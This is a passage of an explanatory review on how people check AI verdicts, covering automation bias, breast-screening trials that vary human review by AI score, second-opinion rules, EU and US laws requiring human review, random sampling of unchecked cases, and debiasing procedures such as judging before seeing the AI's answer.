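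People rejected slightly fewer of the AI's values when rejecting one meant typing in the right value, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct values. Their position resembled an auditor's, because accepting a value finished the job and rejecting it created more work. The abstract says that the requirement reduced engagement, but overall accuracy was slightly higher with it (68% compared with 66%). In an analysis that adjusted for people's characteristics, accuracy was about the same either way.

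Laziness is therefore only one possible explanation. People who had to supply the right value had to find it in the table, and some may have discovered while looking that the AI was right, in which case the requirement increased their scrutiny. Others may have suspected an error but accepted the AI's value because they couldn't work out the right one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person look for errors and another correct them, so that nobody can avoid work by accepting a value.

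The bonus had no clear effect, perhaps because it was small and most people could not expect to win it. People may also have been trying already but found the task too hard, and more effort would have helped little if they didn't understand the figures they were checking. They caught 82% of errors in which the number itself was wrong, such as when two digits were confused, and about 77% of those in which the AI had taken a number from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure. One correct value was so confusing that only 21% of people accepted it.

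Attitudes to AI made more difference than anything the researchers varied. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. The result held after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But the researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may have caused the difference.

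The advantage of sceptics also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In this experiment, four of the seven values were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct values, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 20%. On these seven tables, the sceptic would be right 70% of the time and the enthusiast 69%. If only 5% of the AI's values were wrong, the enthusiast would be right 79% of the time and the sceptic 70%, though the sceptic would still catch more of the errors. An organisation choosing its checkers would have to decide whether a missed error or a needless correction does more harm.

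The workers spent almost as long on wrong values (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). Time spent had almost no simple correlation with how accurately they checked, although workers who took longer did catch more errors once the researchers controlled for their other characteristics. The average times don't show whether workers spent less time on the values they accepted than on those they rejected.

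*Bias in the Loop* also can't show whether agreement with an AI reduces scrutiny. People saw the AI's value before forming their own view, so there was no prior judgement for it to match. The study had no comparison group without AI either, and people might have made most of the mistakes about the counting rules unaided.

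## Rules that set the amount of review by the verdict

An organisation can set a rule in advance for how thoroughly to check an AI's verdicts, rather than leaving that to each reviewer. Many such rules make the amount of checking depend on what the AI said (verdict-dependent review). For example, a hospital might have two radiologists read every scan that an AI scores as high-risk and one radiologist read the rest.

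Organisations and lawmakers have tried giving extra review to alarms, to disagreements between the reviewer and the AI, and to verdicts that would harm someone. The alternative is to review every verdict equally. Which approach is better depends on how often each kind of verdict is wrong and how much harm the errors do.

### What a check of each verdict finds

Suppose an AI screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have. It flags 90% of the sick people and clears 90% of the healthy ones.

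| | AI raises an alarm | AI clears the person |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 90 | 10 |
| Healthy | 990 | 8,910 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 |
| Share of verdicts that are wrong | 91.7% | 0.11% |

If every check finds the truth, checking all 1,080 alarms corrects 990 errors, while checking all 8,920 clearances corrects 10. A check on an alarm is about 818 times as likely to find an error, so a check on a clearance is worth more only if missing a sick person is over about 818 times as harmful as a false alarm.

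This threshold depends heavily on how common the disease is. If 10% of the people were sick, it would fall to about 41, and if half of them were sick, it would fall to 1. It would rise if missed cases were harder to catch on a second look, doubling to about 1,635 if checks found every false alarm but only half the missed cases.

The threshold shows which verdicts to check first, but not whether to check the rest. By the value-of-a-check formula, a £10 check on a clearance is worthwhile if a miss costs more than £8,920. A missed cancer could easily cost more than that, so a programme with enough staff might reasonably check the clearances too.

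### More review for alarms

The best test of this rule is MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). In the AI group, an AI scored each woman's scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. The table adds interval cancer counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

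| | One or two readers, with AI | Two readers, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers. The trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, was 12% lower with AI, but chance could explain that difference. Gommers and colleagues give a margin of error from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the new procedure only just passed. It is unlikely to be much worse than double reading, but the trial does not show that it prevents interval cancers.

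The trial also tested more than a rule for how many radiologists read each scan. Radiologists could see the AI's score while they read, and on scans with a score of 8 or more they could turn on marks over suspicious areas. The scores and marks may have produced all the extra detections. A second reader might have found more cancers among the scans that only one radiologist read, but the trial can't show how many.

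Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to create what they call a "beneficial bias". They wanted radiologists to know that cancer was rare among low-scoring scans and more common among high-scoring ones, so that the radiologists would recall fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers in women with high scores. The radiologists were told to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

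The Spanish AITIC trial went further and tested a procedure in which no human read low-risk scans. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the trial, which included 31,301 women in Córdoba between 2022 and 2024. The AI automatically labelled scans with scores of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the others with its help. Every scan also went through the usual reading by two radiologists without AI, so the researchers could compare both procedures on the same women.

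The AI procedure cut the number of readings from 62,602 to 22,768 and raised the number of cancers found from 198 to 228. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, so about 220 more women had further tests. This increase exceeded the limit the researchers had set as acceptable. The local recall rule may have contributed. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the Córdoba programme, reports that the programme recalls a woman whenever either reader wants to, without a discussion between them, so an AI mark that worries one radiologist is enough to cause a recall.

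The usual process found cancer in 11 of the 19,917 scans that nobody would have read under the AI procedure. That is 0.55 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with about 21 per 1,000 among the scans that the AI did not clear. Nine of the 11 were on three-dimensional mammograms. In all, the AI procedure missed 24 cancers that the usual process found. The other 13 were on scans that two radiologists had read with AI help, so the lack of a human reader accounts for fewer than half of the misses. The AI procedure also found 54 cancers that the usual process missed.

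Someone has to choose the AI score below which nobody reads a scan. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* compares possible cutoffs using scans from 99,489 Norwegian women. If nobody had read scans with scores of 1 to 5, radiologists would have had 55% fewer scans to read and would have missed 15 of the 688 cancers they found. If scans with scores of 6 and 7 had also gone unread, radiologists would have had another 15,297 fewer to read and would have missed six more cancers, or one for about every 2,550 additional unread scans. A programme short of radiologists might accept that, especially if they used the time to find more cancers elsewhere.

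The main argument for giving alarms more review is that radiologists spend more of their time on the scans most likely to show cancer. But this also makes the amount of review depend on the AI's calibration. In MASAI, the manufacturer had calibrated the AI to give each score to about a tenth of scans, but only 7.2% received a 10, so fewer scans than expected had a second reader. If a new mammography machine changed the images and lowered the scores, even fewer scans would have two readers, although nobody had decided to reduce review.

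A programme can avoid this risk by adding review for alarms without reducing review elsewhere, as Eisemann and colleagues did with PRAIM's safety net, but this saves little or no work.

### More review for disagreement

A hospital can also ask for another opinion when the reviewer and the AI disagree. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) tested this rule for one type of disagreement in the GEMINI study in Aberdeen. Human readers first screened 10,889 women in the usual way, without seeing the AI's results. If they cleared a scan that the AI had flagged for recall, the scan went to an additional review, in which readers could see what the AI had marked.

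The additional reviews of these 1,345 scans led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 122 reviews. Routine screening had already found 106 other cancers. Most of the additional reviews (63%) took no more than 30 seconds. When readers rejected the AI's suggestion, the most common reason was that the breast had not changed notably since the previous mammogram. Reviews that ended in a recall tended to take longer, though readers would naturally spend longer on a scan that worried them.

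Both the usual readers and the AI cleared about 9,000 scans, so these scans had no additional review. Any cancers in this group would be false confirmations. De Vries and colleagues did not yet have the three years of follow-up that would show how many women in the study developed cancer before their next screening.

The researchers also simulated skipping the second human reading when the first reader and the AI both cleared a scan. With the AI at one of its more sensitive settings, this would have cut the workload by 37% without missing any of the cancers that routine screening found. Combined with the additional reviews, it would have cut the workload by up to 31% and found 10% more cancers than routine screening.

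However, the first readers in the simulation had not seen the AI's verdict, and they knew that another person would read the scan. A first reader who knows that only an AI will check her work might read more carefully, or she might trust the AI to catch her mistakes. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can't capture such changes. If a first reader could see the AI's verdict before deciding, her agreement with it would also be weaker evidence that the scan was normal.

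### The dispute over second opinions

Medical ethicists have argued about whether a doctor needs another human opinion when an AI agrees with her. *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) and the longer paper it summarises propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor makes a diagnosis, then consults an AI, and consults another doctor if the AI disagrees.

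Kempt and Nagel start from how doctors settle disagreements with each other. A doctor who rejects a colleague's diagnosis has to justify doing so, and the two can exchange reasons until one changes her mind or they see what further evidence they need. An AI can't exchange reasons this way, so when it disagrees with a doctor, she needs to discuss the case with another doctor. If the AI agrees with her, Kempt and Nagel think she has no reason to suppose she is mistaken.

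Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reject this last step. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, so a doctor should know why somebody agrees with her before she treats the agreement as confirmation. With an opaque AI, she often can't find out. Jongsma and Sand conclude that if disagreement with an AI requires another doctor's opinion, agreement does too.

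However, they do not simply recommend a second human opinion in every case. They point out that this would make diagnosis slower than it was without AI, which may be a good reason to reject Kempt and Nagel's rule. They also discuss other approaches, such as making AI easier to understand and training doctors to monitor its accuracy.

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, argue that the dispute depends on how common and how harmful false confirmation is. Their simulations suggest that it would be widespread in clinical practice. They write that it would decrease diagnostic accuracy "to between 5% and 30%", which presumably means by 5% to 30%. They advise doctors to decide before consulting the AI and to examine its explanations critically, and they suggest prompts reminding doctors that the AI may be confirming a mistake.

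False confirmation does harm only when it prevents a correction, so the harm depends on what the AI replaces. If a hospital replaces human second opinions with an AI, it could lose many corrections. If its doctors previously worked alone, the AI's agreement can prevent only the corrections they would have made on their own.

The skin cancer diagnoses that Wies and colleagues counted give an idea of how much extra review each position would require. Doctor and AI disagreed in 505 of 1,508 cases, and the doctor was wrong in 71% of those. Kempt and Nagel's rule would send all 505 to another doctor. Requiring another opinion after agreement too would add the other 1,003 cases, and the doctor was wrong in 150 (15%) of them.

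An error rate of 15% could justify a second opinion for a disease as serious as melanoma, provided that the second doctor doesn't tend to make the same mistakes. In breast screening, a reader and an AI who both clear a scan are almost always right, so a second opinion would find far fewer errors for the same effort. A hospital could therefore sensibly require a second opinion when a doctor and an AI agree about a suspicious mole, but not when they agree about a routine mammogram.

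A rule that adds work only after disagreement also gives people a reason to agree. Kempt and Nagel foresee that a doctor might consult the AI first and then work out a diagnosis to match. If doctors did this often, few disagreements would be recorded and the rule would rarely apply. The data checkers studied by Beck and colleagues rejected slightly fewer values when rejecting one meant more work, though laziness was only one possible reason. Kempt and Nagel suggest withholding the AI's response until the doctor has given her own diagnosis, and also appealing to doctors' ethics. Withholding the response seems more dependable, since it would not rely on a tired doctor choosing the slower option.

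Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, question whether any general rule can settle disagreements between doctors and AI. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor would rather monitor the patient without treatment. Consulting a second doctor could cause a dangerous delay, and that doctor might suggest a third option.

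In this example, the AI and the doctor may both be partly right. The AI can compare the patient with many similar ones, while the doctor knows that the patient is stable and worried about bleeding. The doctor might settle on a shorter course of blood thinners, which neither suggested at first. Pozzi and colleagues therefore think disagreement can improve a decision, and they criticise the assumption that agreement is unproblematic. Because their example is a treatment choice, it is a weaker objection to second opinions on whether a mole is cancerous, where there is a right answer and usually time to ask for one.

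### More review for verdicts that harm someone

Some laws require more review when acting on a verdict could harm a person. The EU's AI Act, for example, does this for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The law doesn't require anyone to check when the system finds no match.

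This requirement will apply from 2 December 2027, under amendments from July 2026 published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Systems already on the market or in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Checking matches makes sense because a false match could lead to the detention of an innocent person, and because false matches may be common. When a system searches a large crowd for a few people, most of its matches could be wrong, just as most alarms were wrong in the screening example.

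The biggest weakness of the EU rule is that the two-person check doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, someone could lose their freedom or their right to stay in a country because of a false match. People's protection will therefore depend partly on national law.

Article 14 also requires companies that provide high-risk AI to enable the people who oversee it to remain aware of automation bias, whatever the verdict. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. They question whether awareness is enough, and note that the duty falls on providers even though the organisation using the AI controls many of the bias's causes. Workload is one example, since an official with two minutes for each case may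 be aware of automation bias and still have no time to check.

By August 2025, six US states required a doctor or other qualified professional to review a claim before a health insurer could reject it, according to *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025), a summary by the law firm Cooley. One of them was Arizona, where health care providers must review cases independently before a denial, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

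*7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026) lists seven more laws, which take effect between June 2026 and January 2028.

| State | Decisions that AI can't make alone | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Denials based on medical necessity | 11 June 2026 |
| Iowa | Denials, delays and downgrades based on medical necessity | 1 July 2026 |
| Alabama | Coverage decisions | 1 October 2026 |
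| Colorado | Denials based on medical necessity | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia | Coverage decisions | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah | Denials based on medical necessity | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Changing a claim to a cheaper billing code | 1 January 2028 |

National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) reports that Iowa lets an AI carry out the first review of a request for treatment but requires a qualified person to make any decision to deny or downgrade it. Georgia lets AI take part in decisions but requires human review, with a clinician's participation, before any adverse decision. Similar bills failed in New Hampshire and Louisiana in 2026, and others were still pending in Pennsylvania and Oklahoma in July.

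The federal government could still weaken these laws. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, warns in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* that an executive order on state AI laws threatens enforcement of these laws. The order required the Commerce Department to evaluate state laws by 11 March 2026. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), the department had not published its evaluation by mid-2026, and the Justice Department had taken little action.

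Denials warrant more checking than approvals because a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money. An insurer that hopes to save money also wants denials, so without the check the laws require, its staff may have little reason to question them.

But specifying who must make a decision doesn't ensure that they examine the case. A doctor could approve hundreds of AI-recommended denials after a glance at each, and an insurer could claim that AI was not the sole basis for any of them. Washington's law goes further by requiring the reviewer to consider the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and the recommendation of the clinician who requested the treatment. Utah's law requires independent medical judgement. A regulator would still need evidence of how reviewers worked to know whether they had complied.

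Some states also collect information about denials. Washington will require insurers to report the percentage of denials in which AI played a part. Maryland requires quarterly reports on whether insurers used AI in adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association. These reports will show how widely insurers use AI, but not how often it is wrong. They also will not identify mistaken approvals, which can expose patients to unnecessary treatment and which few patients would appeal.

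### The same review for every verdict

In European breast screening, the standard practice is for two radiologists to read every mammogram, whether or not the first suspects cancer. A programme that kept this practice and added an AI would read the scans the AI cleared as many times as the scans it flagged.

Equal review doesn't depend on the AI's calibration, and reviewers save no work by agreeing with the AI. It also produces the evidence an organisation needs to judge the AI, since people examine cases with every kind of verdict. This is especially useful when a system is new to a hospital and nobody knows how often its clearances are wrong there.

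Reviewing alarms and clearances at the same rate corrects fewer errors for the same number of checks. In the screening example, 1,080 checks would cover every alarm and correct 990 errors. If reviewers spread those checks evenly over all 10,000 people, they would correct about 107 false alarms and one missed case. To correct all ten missed cases, they would have to check every clearance. MASAI is also evidence against the idea that more reading always improves screening, because radiologists in the control group did far more readings but found fewer cancers. However, they didn't have the AI's help, so the trial doesn't show that a second reading of low-risk scans is worthless.

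Equal review doesn't guarantee equal scrutiny, either. Two radiologists may both read a scan, but either could hurry after seeing that the AI tagged it "normal". Two readers can miss cancers even without AI. ecancer reports estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20 to 30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram.

### Errors in cases that nobody checks

An organisation that checks only some verdicts, which is called partial verification, learns about errors only in those verdicts. A reviewer who checks all 1,080 alarms in the example will find that 90 are real and 990 are false, but she will not learn that the AI missed ten sick people.

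Now suppose that 180 of the 10,000 people were sick instead of 100, and that the AI found 90 of them. With nearly the same false-alarm rate, it could again produce 1,080 alarms, of which 90 were real. The reviewer would see the same results, although this AI found only half the sick people instead of 90%. If she calculated its performance from the cases she had checked, she would conclude in both situations that it found every sick person.

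Any rule that exempts some verdicts from review leaves their error rate unknown. If an organisation checks only alarms, it doesn't learn how often clearances are wrong. If it checks only disagreements, it can't measure false confirmation, and errors that people and the AI share will make the AI look more accurate than it is. An insurer that reviews only denials won't learn how many approvals were mistaken.

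AITIC's researchers knew about the 11 cancers in cleared scans only because radiologists read every scan in the trial. A hospital using only the AI procedure would have missed all of them at the time. The trial's researchers say in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* that such a hospital would need automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI. The AI can misread a good image, so the monitoring would have to include the true outcomes of some cleared cases.

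In breast screening, interval cancers eventually provide some outcomes for women who weren't recalled, but radiologists learn much sooner whether an alarm was correct. Hernström and colleagues found that AI raised cancer detection by 20% among the first 80,000 women in MASAI and by 29% in the whole trial. They suggest that radiologists may have come to trust the AI more as they learned the outcomes of the women they recalled. That feedback could justify more trust in the AI's high scores, but it gave them little information about cancers among women with low scores.

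An organisation can fill this gap by checking a random sample of the cases it would otherwise leave alone. Suppose it checks 3,000 clearances and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean checks in a row would be

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The organisation can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 0.1%. If the checks find no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks. After 300 such checks, the limit is about 1%, which is barely enough to rule out the AI that missed 90 sick people.

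The number of checks needed depends very little on the total number of cases, so a larger organisation can monitor its AI by checking a much smaller share of its clearances. Three thousand checks would be a third of the clearances in the example, but only 3% at an organisation with 100,000 clearances a year.

An organisation can estimate its error rate by checking a sample of cases, but this corrects few of the errors. In the example, three thousand checks would find about three of the ten missed cases, and the other seven people would still go without treatment. Sampling is therefore most useful for deciding whether to check more. If the error rate is higher than expected, the organisation can extend the checks or stop clearing cases automatically.

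The calculation also assumes that the checks find every error. If they find only half, 3,000 checks that turn up no errors show only that the error rate is below about 0.2%. A second reader who tends to overlook the same cancers as the AI would make the error rate look even lower. The organisation must also choose the cases at random, because picking the ones that look suspicious will give a misleading estimate. The result applies only to the AI and the patient group tested, so the organisation would have to sample again after a software update or a change in equipment.

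Hospitals could use the same method as a compromise between Kempt and Nagel's rule and a second opinion in every case, sending all disagreements and a random 5% of agreements to another doctor. In the dermatology data, that would have meant about 50 extra opinions instead of 1,003. Seven or eight of those 50 diagnoses would probably have been wrong, enough to show the hospital that agreement with the AI was not a safe reason to stop checking.

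## Procedures that keep checking independent of the verdict

A review rule can set how many people look at a case, but it can't ensure that each one looks equally hard. Some procedures aim to keep reviewers' effort steady whatever the AI said, by changing what they know, write down or ask themselves during a check. Researchers have mostly tested these procedures on wrong AI advice in general, and those tests don't show whether they work when the AI agrees with the reviewer or says nothing is wrong.

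### Judging first

The simplest procedure is for the reviewer to record her own answer before she sees the AI's. If a radiologist hasn't yet seen the AI's "normal" tag, it can't lead her to hurry her first reading, though it can still affect whether she looks again.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain. Each person read witness statements about three crimes and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI also assessed each case, and its third assessment contradicted the statements. About half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the rest judged it afterwards.

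On the third case, 66% of people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong assessment judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. This shows how much harm a wrong verdict can do, but not that judging first improves the final decision, because the people who judged first had not yet seen the AI's mistake. Once they saw it and could confirm or change their judgment, only 43% were right, compared with 34% of the others at that step, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

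Few people adopted the AI's wrong assessment outright. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with the AI and 32 gave the right answer, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". Many of them had probably been unsure from the start, but at least seven must have switched from the right answer to "medium".

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, used a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen a wrong assessment rated innocent-looking defendants about 10 points guiltier than people who hadn't, and guilty-looking defendants about 9 points less guilty. Wrong assessments of innocence therefore misled people about as much as wrong assessments of guilt. After both groups had seen the AI's assessments, only about 30% of each group were right on all three cases where the AI was wrong.

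Judging before seeing the AI's advice did improve final answers in another test of misleading advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to see AI advice before judging, after judging or not at all. The trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios, and half the advice was misleading. In one scenario, the misleading advice treated a quiet student as disengaged, although the student took notes and finished the work.

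When the advice was misleading, the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason were 1.9 times as high for people who judged first. When the advice was good, their odds were 0.82 times as high. Chance could explain the second difference, but the data don't rule out a real loss.

This loss matters more when the AI is very good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, an AI working alone scored 87%. Clinicians scored 85% when they used it as a first opinion, 82% when they used it as a second opinion and 75% without it. The overall gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

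In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's flags at once, and eight recorded provisional answers before seeing them. Judging first made radiologists less likely to report findings the AI had flagged (65%, compared with 71% for those who saw the flags at once), but it had no clear effect on how often they reported findings the AI had not flagged (8%, compared with 7%).

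On findings that radiologists usually agree about, when the AI was wrong, accuracy was 66% with judging first and 62% without it. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. At those rates, judging first would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings, but this AI was wrong on about 6%. However, the differences are small compared with their margins of error, and the calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful.

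Radiologists who judged first took no more time on average, but they found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% for the others.

The radiologists could also say that they would want a colleague's opinion on a finding. The table shows how often they did.

| | Saw the AI's flags at once | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reported the finding, AI did not flag it | 11% | 6% |
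| AI flagged the finding, radiologist did not report it | 2% | 1% |
| Both reported the finding | 1% | 3% |

Radiologists who judged first wanted fewer second opinions after a disagreement, which could leave more mistakes uncorrected. But their requests depended less on whether the AI agreed with them. For findings they reported, they asked for a colleague's opinion twice as often when the AI disagreed as when it agreed, compared with 11 times as often for radiologists who saw the AI's flags at once. Those who judged first may have decided whether to ask before the AI could influence them, and Fogliato and colleagues report that they often spent little time on its output afterwards. The percentages behind these ratios are imprecise because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

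### Giving the AI a judgement to confirm

Judging first may make people surer of mistakes they share with the AI. A radiologist who has only glanced at an X-ray may have no firm opinion for the AI to support. Once she has written "no tumour", a verdict of "normal" confirms an answer she has committed to. Confirmation made people surer of their diagnoses in Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment, so she may become surer of hers even if she and the AI are both wrong.

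A firm first answer can also be harder to correct. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), an analysis of 27 people who sometimes disagreed with an AI found that they adopted its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% when they were most confident. Some of this difference is sensible, since confident people are often right.

The veterinary study allows a rough estimate of how common false confirmation is. Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answers were right on 90% of findings, the AI was right on 94%, and their answers matched on 89%. Both were therefore wrong on about 2.5% of findings, or about 260 shared mistakes across the eight radiologists. That is roughly four times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Yet the radiologists changed only about five of the more than 9,000 answers that already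 matched the AI's.

The estimate is sensitive to rounding. The researchers also chose X-rays that experts had disagreed about and took the majority opinion as the right answer, so some of the "mistakes" may be reasonable readings. The same calculation gives about 3% for radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start, so there is no sign that committing to an answer first created extra shared mistakes.

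Judging first also makes agreement better evidence that the answer is right. In the earlier example, the reviewer is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, with independent errors. If she judges first, 2.7% of their agreed answers will be wrong. If she sees the verdict first and adopts it without checking in half of all cases, 6.9% will be wrong. Her greater confidence after agreement is therefore partly justified when she judges first, though less so if she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

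A hospital could try to avoid this problem by showing the AI's verdict only when it contradicts the radiologist, as PRAIM's safety net did for scans the AI rated suspicious. But a radiologist who knows this rule will understand that no message means the AI agrees.

### Considering the opposite

In the 1979 death penalty experiment, people on each side found the study that supported their own view more convincing. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a remedy in *Considering the opposite*. They told some people to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The first instruction reduced the bias more.

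A second experiment found the same advantage when people tested their impressions of someone's personality. Materials that simply made the opposite possibility more noticeable also worked better than the appeal to fairness.

Lord and colleagues argue that such biases come from failing to think of possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. Telling people to be fair doesn't bring those possibilities to mind, and someone who thinks she is already being fair will see nothing to change. Asking how she would have judged the opposite result gives her something specific to do. If she would have criticised a study's small sample had the study contradicted her, she can make the same criticism when it supports her.

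A radiologist who receives a "normal" verdict could ask where she would look if the AI had reported a tumour. A manager who welcomes a low score for an applicant could ask whether he would have accepted a high score on the same evidence. The procedure could therefore help with verdicts that match people's views, reassure them or give them the result they wanted. Its original test included evidence that supported people's views, but that evidence came from research studies, not from an AI.

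Later tests have mostly concerned anchoring, in which a suggested number shifts people's judgments towards it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a number influenced experts less when they listed arguments against it. The benefit was less consistent in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, where people rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Considering the opposite lowered the average cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75 and the stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 74% to 68%, but it had no clear effect on the service rating. The researchers appear to have used one-sided tests, and both reductions would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in two-sided tests.

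*AI assessment changes human behavior* reports an experiment that applied the idea to people's expectations of AI rather than to AI verdicts. Some participants had to write down why an algorithm that assesses people might be good at the opposite of what they expected. They were also told to imagine being as unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, so the instruction combined the two approaches that Lord and colleagues had compared.

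A reviewer has to think of the opposite case herself, which takes time. A language model can write arguments for both answers, but in Recchia and colleagues' experiment this did not reliably improve accuracy. A radiologist who imagines a tumour on every healthy film may also start to call back more healthy patients for further tests. The procedure may suit a few important decisions better than thousands of mammograms. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) suggests it for parole hearings, where board members could explain why the opposite decision might be right.

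### Hiding the verdict until the method is fixed

Scientists, too, may search their equipment and software for faults after a surprising measurement but stop looking after an expected one. Some physicists prevent this with blind analysis. For example, a computer adds a secret number to the data or swaps the labels on two groups, and the researchers find faults and choose their corrections before they see the real result. The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended the method to other fields in a 2015 article in *Nature*.

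Reviewers of AI could choose their method in advance too. An auditor could write down which invoices to test, and what would count as a misstatement, before opening the software's result. A programmer could write tests before reading a coding agent's claim that its repair works. Their planned checks would then be the same whether the verdict was welcome, expected or neither.

This would keep the verdict from influencing which checks people choose, but it could still affect how carefully they carry them out. An auditor who has seen a clean result may read the invoices she chose quickly. To prevent that, she would have to finish the checks before seeing the result or give them to a colleague who doesn't know it.

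There is some evidence that fixing criteria in advance reduces bias. Axt and To describe a hiring experiment in which committing to the criteria beforehand eliminated gender bias. That supports using the procedure to counter stereotypes, and perhaps wishful thinking, but it doesn't show that people would check an AI's clean results more carefully.

Forensic scientists have developed a related method, called linear sequential unmasking, in which an examiner receives information in stages. Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed it in 2015. A fingerprint examiner documents the mark from the crime scene before she sees the suspect's print, because a clear print from the suspect might lead her to see matching details in a smudged mark. She can revise her notes afterwards, but she has to record the changes.

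Dror and colleagues showed in 2012 that a computer's output can mislead fingerprint examiners. When they changed the order of the candidates that a fingerprint database had suggested, examiners made more false identifications near the top of the list.

Staged disclosure may avoid the problem with judging first, because the reviewer can record observations instead of a conclusion. If a radiologist writes "round shadow, upper left lung, blurred edge", an AI verdict of "normal" can't confirm a diagnosis she hasn't made, and it leaves the shadow unexplained. This helps less if she saw nothing unusual, since her notes would then amount to a diagnosis of "normal".

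Both methods delay the verdict, which could be harmful in an emergency. Using them to catch AI verdicts that are falsely reassuring or wrongly agree with the reviewer extends them from other fields, and the studies described here don't test that use.

### Warnings about AI error

Warnings take much less effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report three experiments in which people classified tissue samples for a made-up disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on 10, which all had the same mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

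In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest received no figure. In the other two experiments, the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across its groups.

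| Experiment | Participants | Warned of errors | Not warned | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 175 | 13% | 29% | – |
| Second | 198 | 17% | 30% | – |
| Third | 243 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

People who read "80% correct" made errors on 20% of these samples. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically reliable.

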